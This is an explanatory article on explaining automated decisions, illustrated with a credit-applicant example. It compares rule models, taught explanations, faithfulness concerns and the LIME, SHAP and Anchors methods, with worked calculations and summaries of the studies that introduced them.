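# Explaining automated decisions with rules, taught explanations and model-agnostic toolkits

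## What an explanation of an automated decision is

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate who is likely to repay a loan, which treatment suits a patient, and who is likely to be arrested again after release. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the model produced its output, either for one person or for everyone it handles. Computer scientists have built programs that produce these accounts since the 1970s. The field is now called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and its researchers still disagree about what should count as an explanation.

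AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, includes a tutorial that uses real, anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit (borrowing secured on the value of a house). Applicant 1272 has 17 satisfactory credit accounts, a credit history that averages 52 months, and a risk estimate of 65, on a scale where higher is better. A small neural network classifies the applicant as "Bad", so the loan is refused and the applicant asks why.

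One possible answer is a list of feature scores for how much each fact in the file raised or lowered the prediction. Under one of the tutorial's models, this applicant's scores include a gain of 0.68 because at least a month has passed since a lender last checked the file, a gain of 0.42 for carrying balances on no more than five revolving accounts such as credit cards, and a loss of 0.43 because the credit history averages 52 months or less.

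Another answer is a rule that the applicant failed. The toolkit's rule learner, run on the same applications, predicts "Bad" for anyone with a risk estimate of 75 or below and 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts. (A second clause covers people with more accounts, and sets the bar at 72.)

The applicant could instead get a reason in a loan officer's words. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples "insufficient salary", "too much existing debt" and "incomplete application".

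The scores come from one model, the rule is a second model, and the neural network that turned down the applicant is a third. The officer's phrase need not come from any model. The three explanations therefore don't describe one event, although they appear to.

### How a model comes to refuse someone

The neural network is a classifier, a program that takes in facts about a case and puts the case in one of several classes. Each fact is called a feature, and the credit data has 23 features for each of 10,459 applications. Every past case also has a label, the answer the classifier should learn to give. Here the label is "Bad" if the borrower fell 90 or more days behind on payments at any time in the 24 months after the account opened, and "Good" otherwise.

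Training adjusts a model so that its outputs match the labels. In the tutorial, the training program changes the network's 262 numbers to classify as many past cases correctly as possible. Developers then test the network on cases they held back from training. It classifies 72.2% of those cases correctly, compared with 69.7% for the two-clause rule.

The label a model is trained to predict limits what any explanation of the model can cover. This model predicts late payment, and the bank then uses that prediction to decide whether to lend and how much. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not explain the bank's decision.

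The network is a black-box model. Anyone with the file can print its 262 numbers, but nobody would learn from them why applicant 1272 failed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for a person to follow and for functions that a company keeps secret, so even a very simple model can be a black box if a company keeps it secret.

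### Local and global, post-hoc and directly interpretable

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the IBM toolkit, sorts explanations using a few distinctions that most of the field shares. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global one covers the behaviour of the whole model. The paper separately distinguishes a directly interpretable model, which most of its audience can understand as it stands, such as a small decision tree, from a post-hoc explanation, which needs an extra method applied after training.

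For applicant 1272, the toolkit produces a post-hoc, local explanation of the neural network. It searches for a small set of changes that would flip the output to "Good" and finds that a risk estimate of about 81, an average history of about 66 months, and 21 satisfactory accounts would do so, with everything else unchanged. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used like this to test whether the decision would have been different. Some post-hoc methods need access to a model's internals, while model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs and so work on any model.

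The two-clause rule is global and directly interpretable. It also gives local explanations without extra work, since one can point to the clause that applied to the applicant.

Arya and colleagues note that a bank could also train the rule learner on the predictions of its existing complex model instead of the repayment records. The result would be a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Its rules would look the same as rules that make the decisions, so the two are easy to confuse. When a rule makes the decisions, the applicant can read from it exactly what happened. A surrogate rule only shows what a different model would have done, so its value depends on how well that model imitates the original.

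Whether a model is "directly interpretable" also depends on the reader. The tutorial applies the phrase to a model with 36 weighted terms, which a statistician can read but most bank customers probably can't.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Hind and colleagues name four audiences.

Decision makers, such as physicians, loan officers and judges, act on a model's recommendations. They want reasons to be confident in a recommendation, and perhaps insight they can use in the next case. They expect explanations in the vocabulary of their own field and have limited patience for complexity.

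People affected by an automated decision want to know whether it was fair to them and what they could change to get a different result. They need an explanation in plain words, without industry terms or formulas.

Regulators want evidence that decisions are safe and fair overall. An explanation of the whole process, including the training data, may be more useful to them than the details of any one case.

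Builders want to know whether the system works as they intended and how to repair it when it doesn't. They can use more technical detail than anyone else.

The same decision can therefore call for different explanations. In Arya and colleagues' examples, a doctor checking a diagnosis may learn most from similar earlier patients, while a developer may learn most from seeing where the model is more or less confident.

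Hind and colleagues also hold that an explanation must justify the decision in a way that "increases trust" in it. This requirement is questionable because some decisions don't deserve trust. The credit tutorial shows how an explanation can increase trust whether or not the decision deserves it. To help a loan officer judge applicant 1272, the toolkit displays five similar past applicants, all marked "Bad". In the tutorial's story, this reassures the officer, who confirms the refusal. But the marks are the network's predictions, not repayment records, and the code picks the five only from applicants the network had classed as "Bad". The officer would have seen the same page even if the network had been wrong about this whole group.

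### Faithful, plausible, useful, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate two properties of explanations. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose the bank decides with the neural network but sends applicant 1272 the two-clause rule as its explanation. The letter reads well, every number in it is true, and the rule reaches the same verdict as the network, so the explanation is plausible. But it is unfaithful, because the network never used the rule. An applicant who believed the letter would raise the risk estimate to 76 and expect a loan. The change that the toolkit found for the network was larger and included a longer credit history, which isn't in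 the rule. That result doesn't prove that 76 would fail, but it leaves the applicant with no reason to think that 76 would be enough.

Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, raise the same worry about models that classify human rights cases. An unfaithful explanation can make arbitrary or biased reasoning look principled. Their experiment suggests that faithfulness can also decline unnoticed. When they added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes in the model, its accuracy and its gaps between demographic groups stayed about the same. But in all five training runs, the words with the highest feature scores became worse at reproducing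 the model's prediction on their own.

A useful explanation helps somebody do something better, but its usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that claims to highlight the words behind each prediction. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the model works. People also can't grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to know already how the model reasoned, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation.

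It also works the other way round. The printout of 262 numbers is completely faithful and almost completely useless.

Explanations that are each plausible can be unhelpful together. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe two notices that the same person might receive about a credit score. The first is praise for keeping credit usage under 30%, with a note that lower is better. The second is a warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Chen and colleagues present these as contradictory, although the user could satisfy both by opening accounts and leaving them idle. Their criticism is still mostly fair, because the user can't tell from the notices how the agency weighs one factor against the other.

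A stable explanation stays the same when someone reruns the method or retrains the model on the same data. Model-agnostic methods can fall short of this because they interpret a model through a sample of its inputs and outputs, so the result can vary with the sample, according to the survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021). Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a system that told every applicant "insufficient salary" would be perfectly stable.

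The link between stability and faithfulness is less clear, at least when the model has been retrained. Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't defend. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical decisions must be unfaithful. But if two models can reach the same decisions through different reasoning, faithful explanations of them should differ.

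Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

### What the first explaining programs left out

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, reasoned with rules that its builders had drawn from medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how it accounted for itself. When the program asked whether an infection had begun in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply: given what it already knew about the organism, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the larger goal that the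 rule served, and HOW brought up the grounds for an earlier conclusion. Physicians cared about this ability. When Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 of them, the power to explain advice came top of 15 possible demands on such a system, with a mean of 1.42 on a scale from −2 to 2. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. (Over half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, so these were not average physicians.)

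MYCIN's answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program printed the rules it was using. But William Clancey, one of the researchers, ran into trouble when he tried to teach medical students with the rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The program worked without that knowledge, so nobody had put it in. Physicians who followed such rules often couldn't justify them either. Ten years after first publishing this analysis, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had come to see a justification less as proof that a rule is correct and more as a record of why its designers preferred it to what they had before.

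The credit rule likewise puts the cutoff at 75, but it doesn't include a reason why a person at 74 should be a worse risk. Rudin states explicitly that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. An applicant who asks "why?" may well want to understand both.

### Three approaches and where they part

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for explaining models without looking inside them. They would let developers use whichever model is most accurate and fit the explanation to the person asking. A bank can then replace its model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and can compare two models in the same terms. They acknowledge that local explanations of a complex model may be inconsistent with one another, and that a black box may be unacceptable where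 an exact explanation is legally or ethically required.

Rudin thinks people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly for data like credit files, whose features already mean something to people.

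Hind and colleagues propose training a model on decisions paired with reasons, so that its explanations are in terms that the people receiving them already use. A new loan officer learns in the same way, from a supervisor who teaches which applications to reject and what reason to give.

Rudin's approach has the clearest claim to faithfulness, since the model is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg still warn against accepting without evidence that a method is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once said this of attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different words, and later work cast doubt on it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept an approximate explanation and try to measure how closely it matches the model. The faithfulness of taught explanations is the most open to doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a similar method, a text generator trained on human-written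 explanations, favours plausibility and does not guarantee any faithfulness.

None of that shows whether explanations help decision makers, which only experiments with people can show. A loan officer might decide better with a rough reason in familiar words than with an exact formula, or might become too ready to agree with the model.

The approaches differ most sharply over what a lender should tell an applicant it refuses, a question the law also addresses. Hind and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method keeps proprietary technology secret. The applicant is told "insufficient salary" but not how the model works. Chen and colleagues want the applicant to see how each variable produces the score. Applicant 1272 could act on either explanation, but could check only the second against the model.

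## Explaining any trained model with LIME, SHAP and Anchors

### Keeping the model and explaining it from outside

A post-hoc, model-agnostic method lets the bank that refused applicant 1272 keep its neural network and still give reasons for each refusal. Such a method runs the model on altered versions of an application and records how the output changes. An outside auditor can use it, as can a company that rents a model and has access to it only over the internet.

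Keeping the network gains the bank little accuracy over the two-clause rule, but the argument for a complex model is stronger with text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no short list of rules could determine whether a sentence is positive, because the vocabulary is too large and words such as "not" change the meaning of others. Many text models also take embeddings as input, long lists of numbers that stand for words, so even a simple model of those numbers would be unreadable. A method that works from outside the model can delete words from the sentence, record the output, and present its results in words. It can also adjust the length of the explanation to the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

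Probably the best argument for explaining a model's predictions is that explanations can expose a bad model whose accuracy figures look good. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on old internet discussion groups to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, which is only slightly better than chance. They then removed by hand many words that wouldn't carry over to other texts, and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong version. Explanations of single predictions made the original classifier's fault obvious, because they listed words like "Posting" and "Host" as evidence. "Posting"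 appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A developer can also run one method on several models. If a neural network, a set of decision trees and a linear model all rely on the same features, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes this check and notes that model-agnostic scores make it easier.

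### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from the same paper as the newsgroup example. It fits a small surrogate model to the black-box model's behaviour around a single case. The surrogate may be badly wrong elsewhere, but it only has to be right nearby. LIME works in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand. For a review the parts are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
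2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original, then fit a linear model to the predictions, using only a few parts. The coefficients of this linear model are the feature scores.

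In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black-box model, *x* is the case, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is that copy written as a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are on or off. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's prediction is from the model's. The closeness weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the paper it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, which limits the surrogate to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K features with lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients by weighted least squares.

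A made-up risk model is small enough to show by hand what these choices do:

risk = 10 + 20·debt + 10·missed + 30·debt·missed

An applicant with heavy debts has debt = 1, and one with missed payments has missed = 1. The last term adds 30 points for anyone with both. Our applicant has both and gets a risk of 70. The risk would be 30 with heavy debts alone, 20 with missed payments alone, and 10 with neither.

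The width σ sets how local the explanation is. If σ is very large, all four versions count equally, and the best-fitting linear model gives debt a score of 35 and missed payments a score of 25. If σ is very small, the version with neither feature hardly counts, and the scores approach 50 and 40. Both pairs are valid. Removing debt lowers the risk by 50 for someone who has missed payments and by 20 for someone who hasn't, and 35 is the average of the two. But the analyst can raise the debt score from 35 to almost 50 just by reducing σ.

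The limit K sets the length of the explanation, and a short explanation may leave out an important feature. With K = 1 and equal weights, LIME reports debt at 35 and leaves out missed payments, even though removing them would cut this applicant's risk by 40.

The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. The linear form has limits too. When they explained why a neural network rated "This is not bad" as positive, LIME gave positive scores to both "not" and "bad". A sum of separate scores can't show that the two words are positive only together.

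LIME takes longer to run when it uses more copies. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees, and around ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. With fewer copies the scores are less stable, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

For tabular data, the meaning of a score also depends on the software's settings. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that LIME's standard library divides each continuous feature into quarters by default, so the score for age is a score for belonging to an age group. With this option off, the score is the change in the prediction per standard deviation of age. Two models can therefore be compared fairly only if the analyst explains both with the same method and settings.

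Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and linear classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, then used LIME to pick ten words. It recovered over 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in a simple model, but it doesn't test whether the sizes of the scores are right or how well LIME works on a complex model.

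The paper also introduces SP-LIME, which gives some view of the whole model by selecting a handful of cases whose explanations cover as many important features as possible without repeating each other. It uses a greedy method, which adds the case that increases coverage most at each step and is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

### Shapley values: dividing a prediction among features

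LIME's scores for the applicant add up to 60 with a wide kernel and about 90 with a narrow one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses game theory to compute scores that always add up to the prediction.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a joint payoff among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. If the employees arrive one at a time, each can be credited with the rise in profit on their arrival. That credit depends on the order, since a salesperson adds little before there is anything to sell. The Shapley value is each employee's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. In SHAP, the employees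 are features and the profit is the model's prediction.

The made-up applicant has two features, so there are two orders in which to add them. Adding debt first raises the risk from 10 to 30, and adding missed payments then raises it to 70, so debt contributes 20 and missed payments contribute 40. Adding missed payments first raises the risk from 10 to 20, and adding debt then raises it to 70, so missed payments contribute 10 and debt contributes 50. The average contributions are 35 for debt and 25 for missed payments, which sum to 60, the difference between 70 and 10.

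For a model with *d* features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to that set, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

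Lundberg and Lee considered all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, and set three requirements. The scores plus a starting value must equal the prediction. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features, its score must not fall. Building on older results in game theory, they proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

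Common software violated the last property. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) started with a small model that predicted disease risk only when both fever and cough were present, then added ten points of risk whenever cough was present. Two standard measures of a feature's overall importance then ranked cough below fever, although cough now mattered more.

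The scores add up, but each one has no simple interpretation. Debt has a score of 35, yet removing it alone would lower the risk by 50, from 70 to 20. Removing missed payments alone would lower it by 40. These two effects sum to 90, more than the whole difference between the applicant and someone with neither problem, because each removal also takes away the 30 points that depend on both. The Shapley value splits these 30 points evenly, 15 to each feature.

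A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it would raise the model's output. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score of 5 for a person with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. For someone with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. Yet curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs a counterfactual explanation.

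One remedy is to report the shared part separately. Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP to interaction values, which for our applicant give 20 to debt itself, 10 to missed payments themselves and 30 to the combination. This makes the explanation longer, since 23 features have 253 pairs. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, also object to single scores because such scores mix a feature's direct influence with its interactions.

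### What it means to remove a feature

The uniqueness proof leaves an important choice open. The formula needs the model's prediction when some features are absent, but most models can't take an incomplete application. Something has to fill the gap, and the Shapley values depend on what it is. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular ways:

- A *baseline* version fills the gap with fixed values, as in the calculation above, where an absent feature became 0.
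- A *marginal* version fills it with values from other people's records and averages the predictions, ignoring what the known features imply about the missing ones.
- A *conditional* version also averages, but only over values that fit the known features.

A fixed baseline is simple but can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues show this with an all-zeros baseline and a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. Being male scores 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if the data code men as 1.

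The other two versions start from the average prediction, so the scores sum to the prediction minus that average. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have both heavy debts and missed payments, while the other half have neither. The average risk is then 40, and our applicant's scores must sum to 30.

| How the method removes a feature | Debt | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
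| Marginal | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Conditional | 15 | 15 | 30 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same person. The conditional scores are equal because, in this population, anyone who knows about the debt also knows about the missed payments, so either fact alone moves the expected risk from 40 to 70.

If the model is instead risk = 10 + 60·debt, which ignores missed payments, the marginal version gives 30 to debt and 0 to missed payments, but the conditional version still gives 15 to each. Chen, Covert and colleagues report the same effect in a real model of mortality risk. The model didn't use body mass index, but conditional scores gave it high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

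The marginal version has the opposite weakness. It runs the model on applicants with debts and no missed payments, who don't exist in this population. A model may make odd predictions for people unlike any in its training data, and the score then reflects those predictions.

Chen, Covert and colleagues accept both versions for different purposes. Marginal scores describe what the model computes, so they suit a developer looking for a fault. Conditional scores describe what information the prediction carries, which may help an investigator who suspects that a model relies on race through a correlated feature. The marginal version seems better for a refused applicant who asks what the model did with the file, since a score for a fact the model never used would be misleading.

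In practice, analysts often choose between the conditional and marginal versions based on which is easier to compute. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to simplify the computation, which turns the conditional version into the marginal one. Conditional averages are hard to estimate. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, the known height is 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in the data has that exact height, so the analyst needs an additional model to guess the unknown features. The two versions give the same result when all features are independent, which is unlikely in a credit file.

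### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula needs a prediction for every combination of present and absent features. The credit data has 23 features, which gives 8,388,608 combinations, and the prediction for each one is an average over other applicants.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids most of this work by treating the problem as a regression, as LIME does. It samples combinations, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. What differs from LIME is the weights. For *d* features, a combination with *k* of them present gets the weight

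$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when all features are present and when none are, so the fit must match those two predictions exactly. Among the other combinations, the weight is largest for those with only one feature present or only one absent. With ten features, each of these counts 70 times as much as a combination with five present. LIME's weights instead keep falling as more features are absent.

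The regression for the small risk model can be solved by hand. The fit must start at 10 and reach 70, so the two scores must sum to 60. In the other two combinations, debt alone adds 20 and missed payments alone add 10, which sum to only 30. These combinations have equal weight, so least squares splits the missing 30 evenly, adding 15 to each. The resulting scores are 35 for debt and 25 for missed payments, the same as those from averaging over orders.

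KernelSHAP's scores also depend on the sample, though the error shrinks as the sample grows. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared estimation methods on three datasets and found that a KernelSHAP variant that pairs each sampled combination of features with its opposite converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that draw more samples for the less certain features did better. KernelSHAP still takes considerable time to run. Patel's explanations took about 2.5 seconds each with 1,500 combinations and 40 background records.

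TreeSHAP is faster because it is limited to decision trees and sums of many trees, which are common for data in tables. A tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. When the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It covers all the combinations of features in one pass down the tree by tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size would reach each leaf.

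Calculating Shapley values directly takes twice as long with each extra feature. TreeSHAP's time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features, it took 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later made the time proportional to the depth instead of its square.

This branch-weighting version approximates conditional scores. Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal scores exactly from a set of background records. The two can disagree whenever features are correlated, so readers need to know which version produced the "SHAP values" in a report. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist that would make researchers state such choices.

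### Anchors: rules that hold a prediction in place

Feature scores don't show which other cases they apply to. Someone who sees that "not" counted as positive in "This movie is not bad" may expect it to count as positive elsewhere, and will be wrong about "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced scores with if-then rules, developing an idea from *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The rule for "This movie is not bad" is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model will almost certainly predict "positive".

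An anchor is a rule that the case being explained satisfies and that nearly guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. Its *precision* is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for a random altered case that satisfies the rule. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered cases that satisfy the rule. The user sets the required precision, 95% in the paper, and the method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach this precision.

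Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk is 50 or more under the small risk model. If 80% of applicants with heavy debts have also missed payments, the rule "debt = 1" has a precision of 80%, which is too low for an anchor. The rule "debt = 1 and missed = 1" has a precision of 100%, so it is an anchor. Its coverage is the share of applicants who have both heavy debts and missed payments.

There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the search builds them up from an empty rule. At each step it tries adding every possible condition, one at a time, and estimates the precision of each resulting rule by running the model on random cases. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many model runs, so the paper borrows an algorithm for finding the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. The algorithm keeps testing the leading rule and its closest rival until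 it is confident, within a small tolerance, that the leader is at least as good. The search keeps the ten best rules at each step so that one poor choice doesn't spoil the result. It accepts a rule only when it is 95% confident that the precision is high enough. A rule that lists every feature of the case always qualifies, so the search always finds an answer.

For a model of 400 decision trees that classified loans from the website Lending Club, one anchor was that a credit score (FICO) of 649 or below leads to the prediction "bad loan". Another was that a score between 649 and 699, with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000, leads to "good loan". On records of released prisoners, an anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" began with "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from this that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

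An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a prediction, but it doesn't show what would change the prediction. A refused borrower with a score of 640 can learn from the first rule that other changes to the application are unlikely to help while the score stays at 649 or below, but not that a score of 650 would be enough.

Anchors gain precision by covering fewer cases. In tests on three datasets and three kinds of model, their average precision on new cases was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but a single anchor covered only between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases. Predictions close to a model's cut-off are the hardest to explain with anchors. When a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more informative in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds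 in its guide to the technique that the method must cut continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

The stated precision also depends on how the method generates altered cases. A rule that holds for 95% of made-up applicants may hold for a smaller share of real applicants.

### The original experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three ways. They first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of the two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents with both classifiers' explanations side by side, and each explanation had at most six words. The experiment compared four combinations of explanation method and document selection, with 100 workers for each. People chose well in all four, and best when LIME produced the explanations and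 SP-LIME picked the documents. A much cruder method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, also worked well. No group judged the documents without explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how much the explanations helped.

Next, the researchers asked workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier without each person's words. Five new people then did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting fifty, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, the classifiers were much better at sorting the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

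The best-known test of LIME used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

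Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group, so some of that rise may come from looking at the same ten pictures a second time. Anybody could also have recognised this flaw once it was highlighted. Even so, the change was large, and it was useful because fewer people trusted a flawed model.

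The SHAP experiments tested whether the scores match human intuition. Lundberg and Lee gave 30 people the sickness score described above. They told another 52 people a story about three men who together earn $1 for each correct answer given by the best scorer among them. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5, which Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and $0. In both cases, people's own divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. In the later study by Lundberg and colleagues, 34 people divided a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough that raised the risk only when both were present. The most common answer was an equal split.

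These participants could see the entire model, so they weren't judging explanations of a hidden one, and nobody in these studies had to predict or decide anything. Their answers show that Shapley values are a plausible way to divide credit, but not that SHAP helps people understand a real model better.

In the Anchors experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people to predict a model's output. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For models of income and re-arrest, each student looked at ten predictions, tried to predict the model's output for ten new cases, and then tried again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. For a model that answers questions about pictures, they predicted 20 answers before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told the students to predict only when very confident and let them answer "I don't know"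 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of attempted predictions that were correct, with the percentage attempted in brackets.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 (79.6) | 68.3 (89.2) | 100.0 (43.1) |
| Re-arrest | 83.1 (63.5) | 98.1 (55.4) | 97.8 (24.6) |
| First picture | 61.5 (39.8) | 57.5 (71.5) | 93.0 (31.9) |
| Second picture | 68.4 (30.8) | 76.3 (54.2) | 98.9 (27.3) |

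Students with anchors were rarely wrong and took at most about half as long per prediction as students with LIME, but they answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the average share of cases answered by the average accuracy on those cases gives a rough figure for correct predictions across all cases. On the income task, this is about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME is also ahead on the other three tasks. Anchors helped by letting people know when they couldn't predict the model. That matters a lot when a wrong guess is harmful, but less when people have to guess anyway.

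After two explanations, LIME was slightly ahead on income, at 89.9% to anchors' 87.4%, but on re-arrest it fell to 72.9% while anchors stayed at 95.8%. Such swings aren't surprising with 26 people divided between methods. Of the 26, 21 preferred anchors.

### How widely people use them now

SHAP and LIME are still standard. Sarpong and Commey describe feature scores as one of the dominant ways people interact with complex models, and Najafi and colleagues call both methods widely used. SHAP spread partly because it was easy to get. By 2018, its algorithm for trees was part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for training sets of trees. Patel compared KernelSHAP and LIME to study how the coding of a feature affects explanations.

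Researchers also use Shapley values in other tests. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit that trains a second classifier to predict a person's protected group, such as gender, from the Shapley values of the decision about them. If the classifier predicts better than chance, the audited model treats the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate.

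LIME's basic procedure now extends to language models. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, alters the words of a prompt, measures how much the output changes, and fits a weighted linear model to find which words affected the output. The method works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

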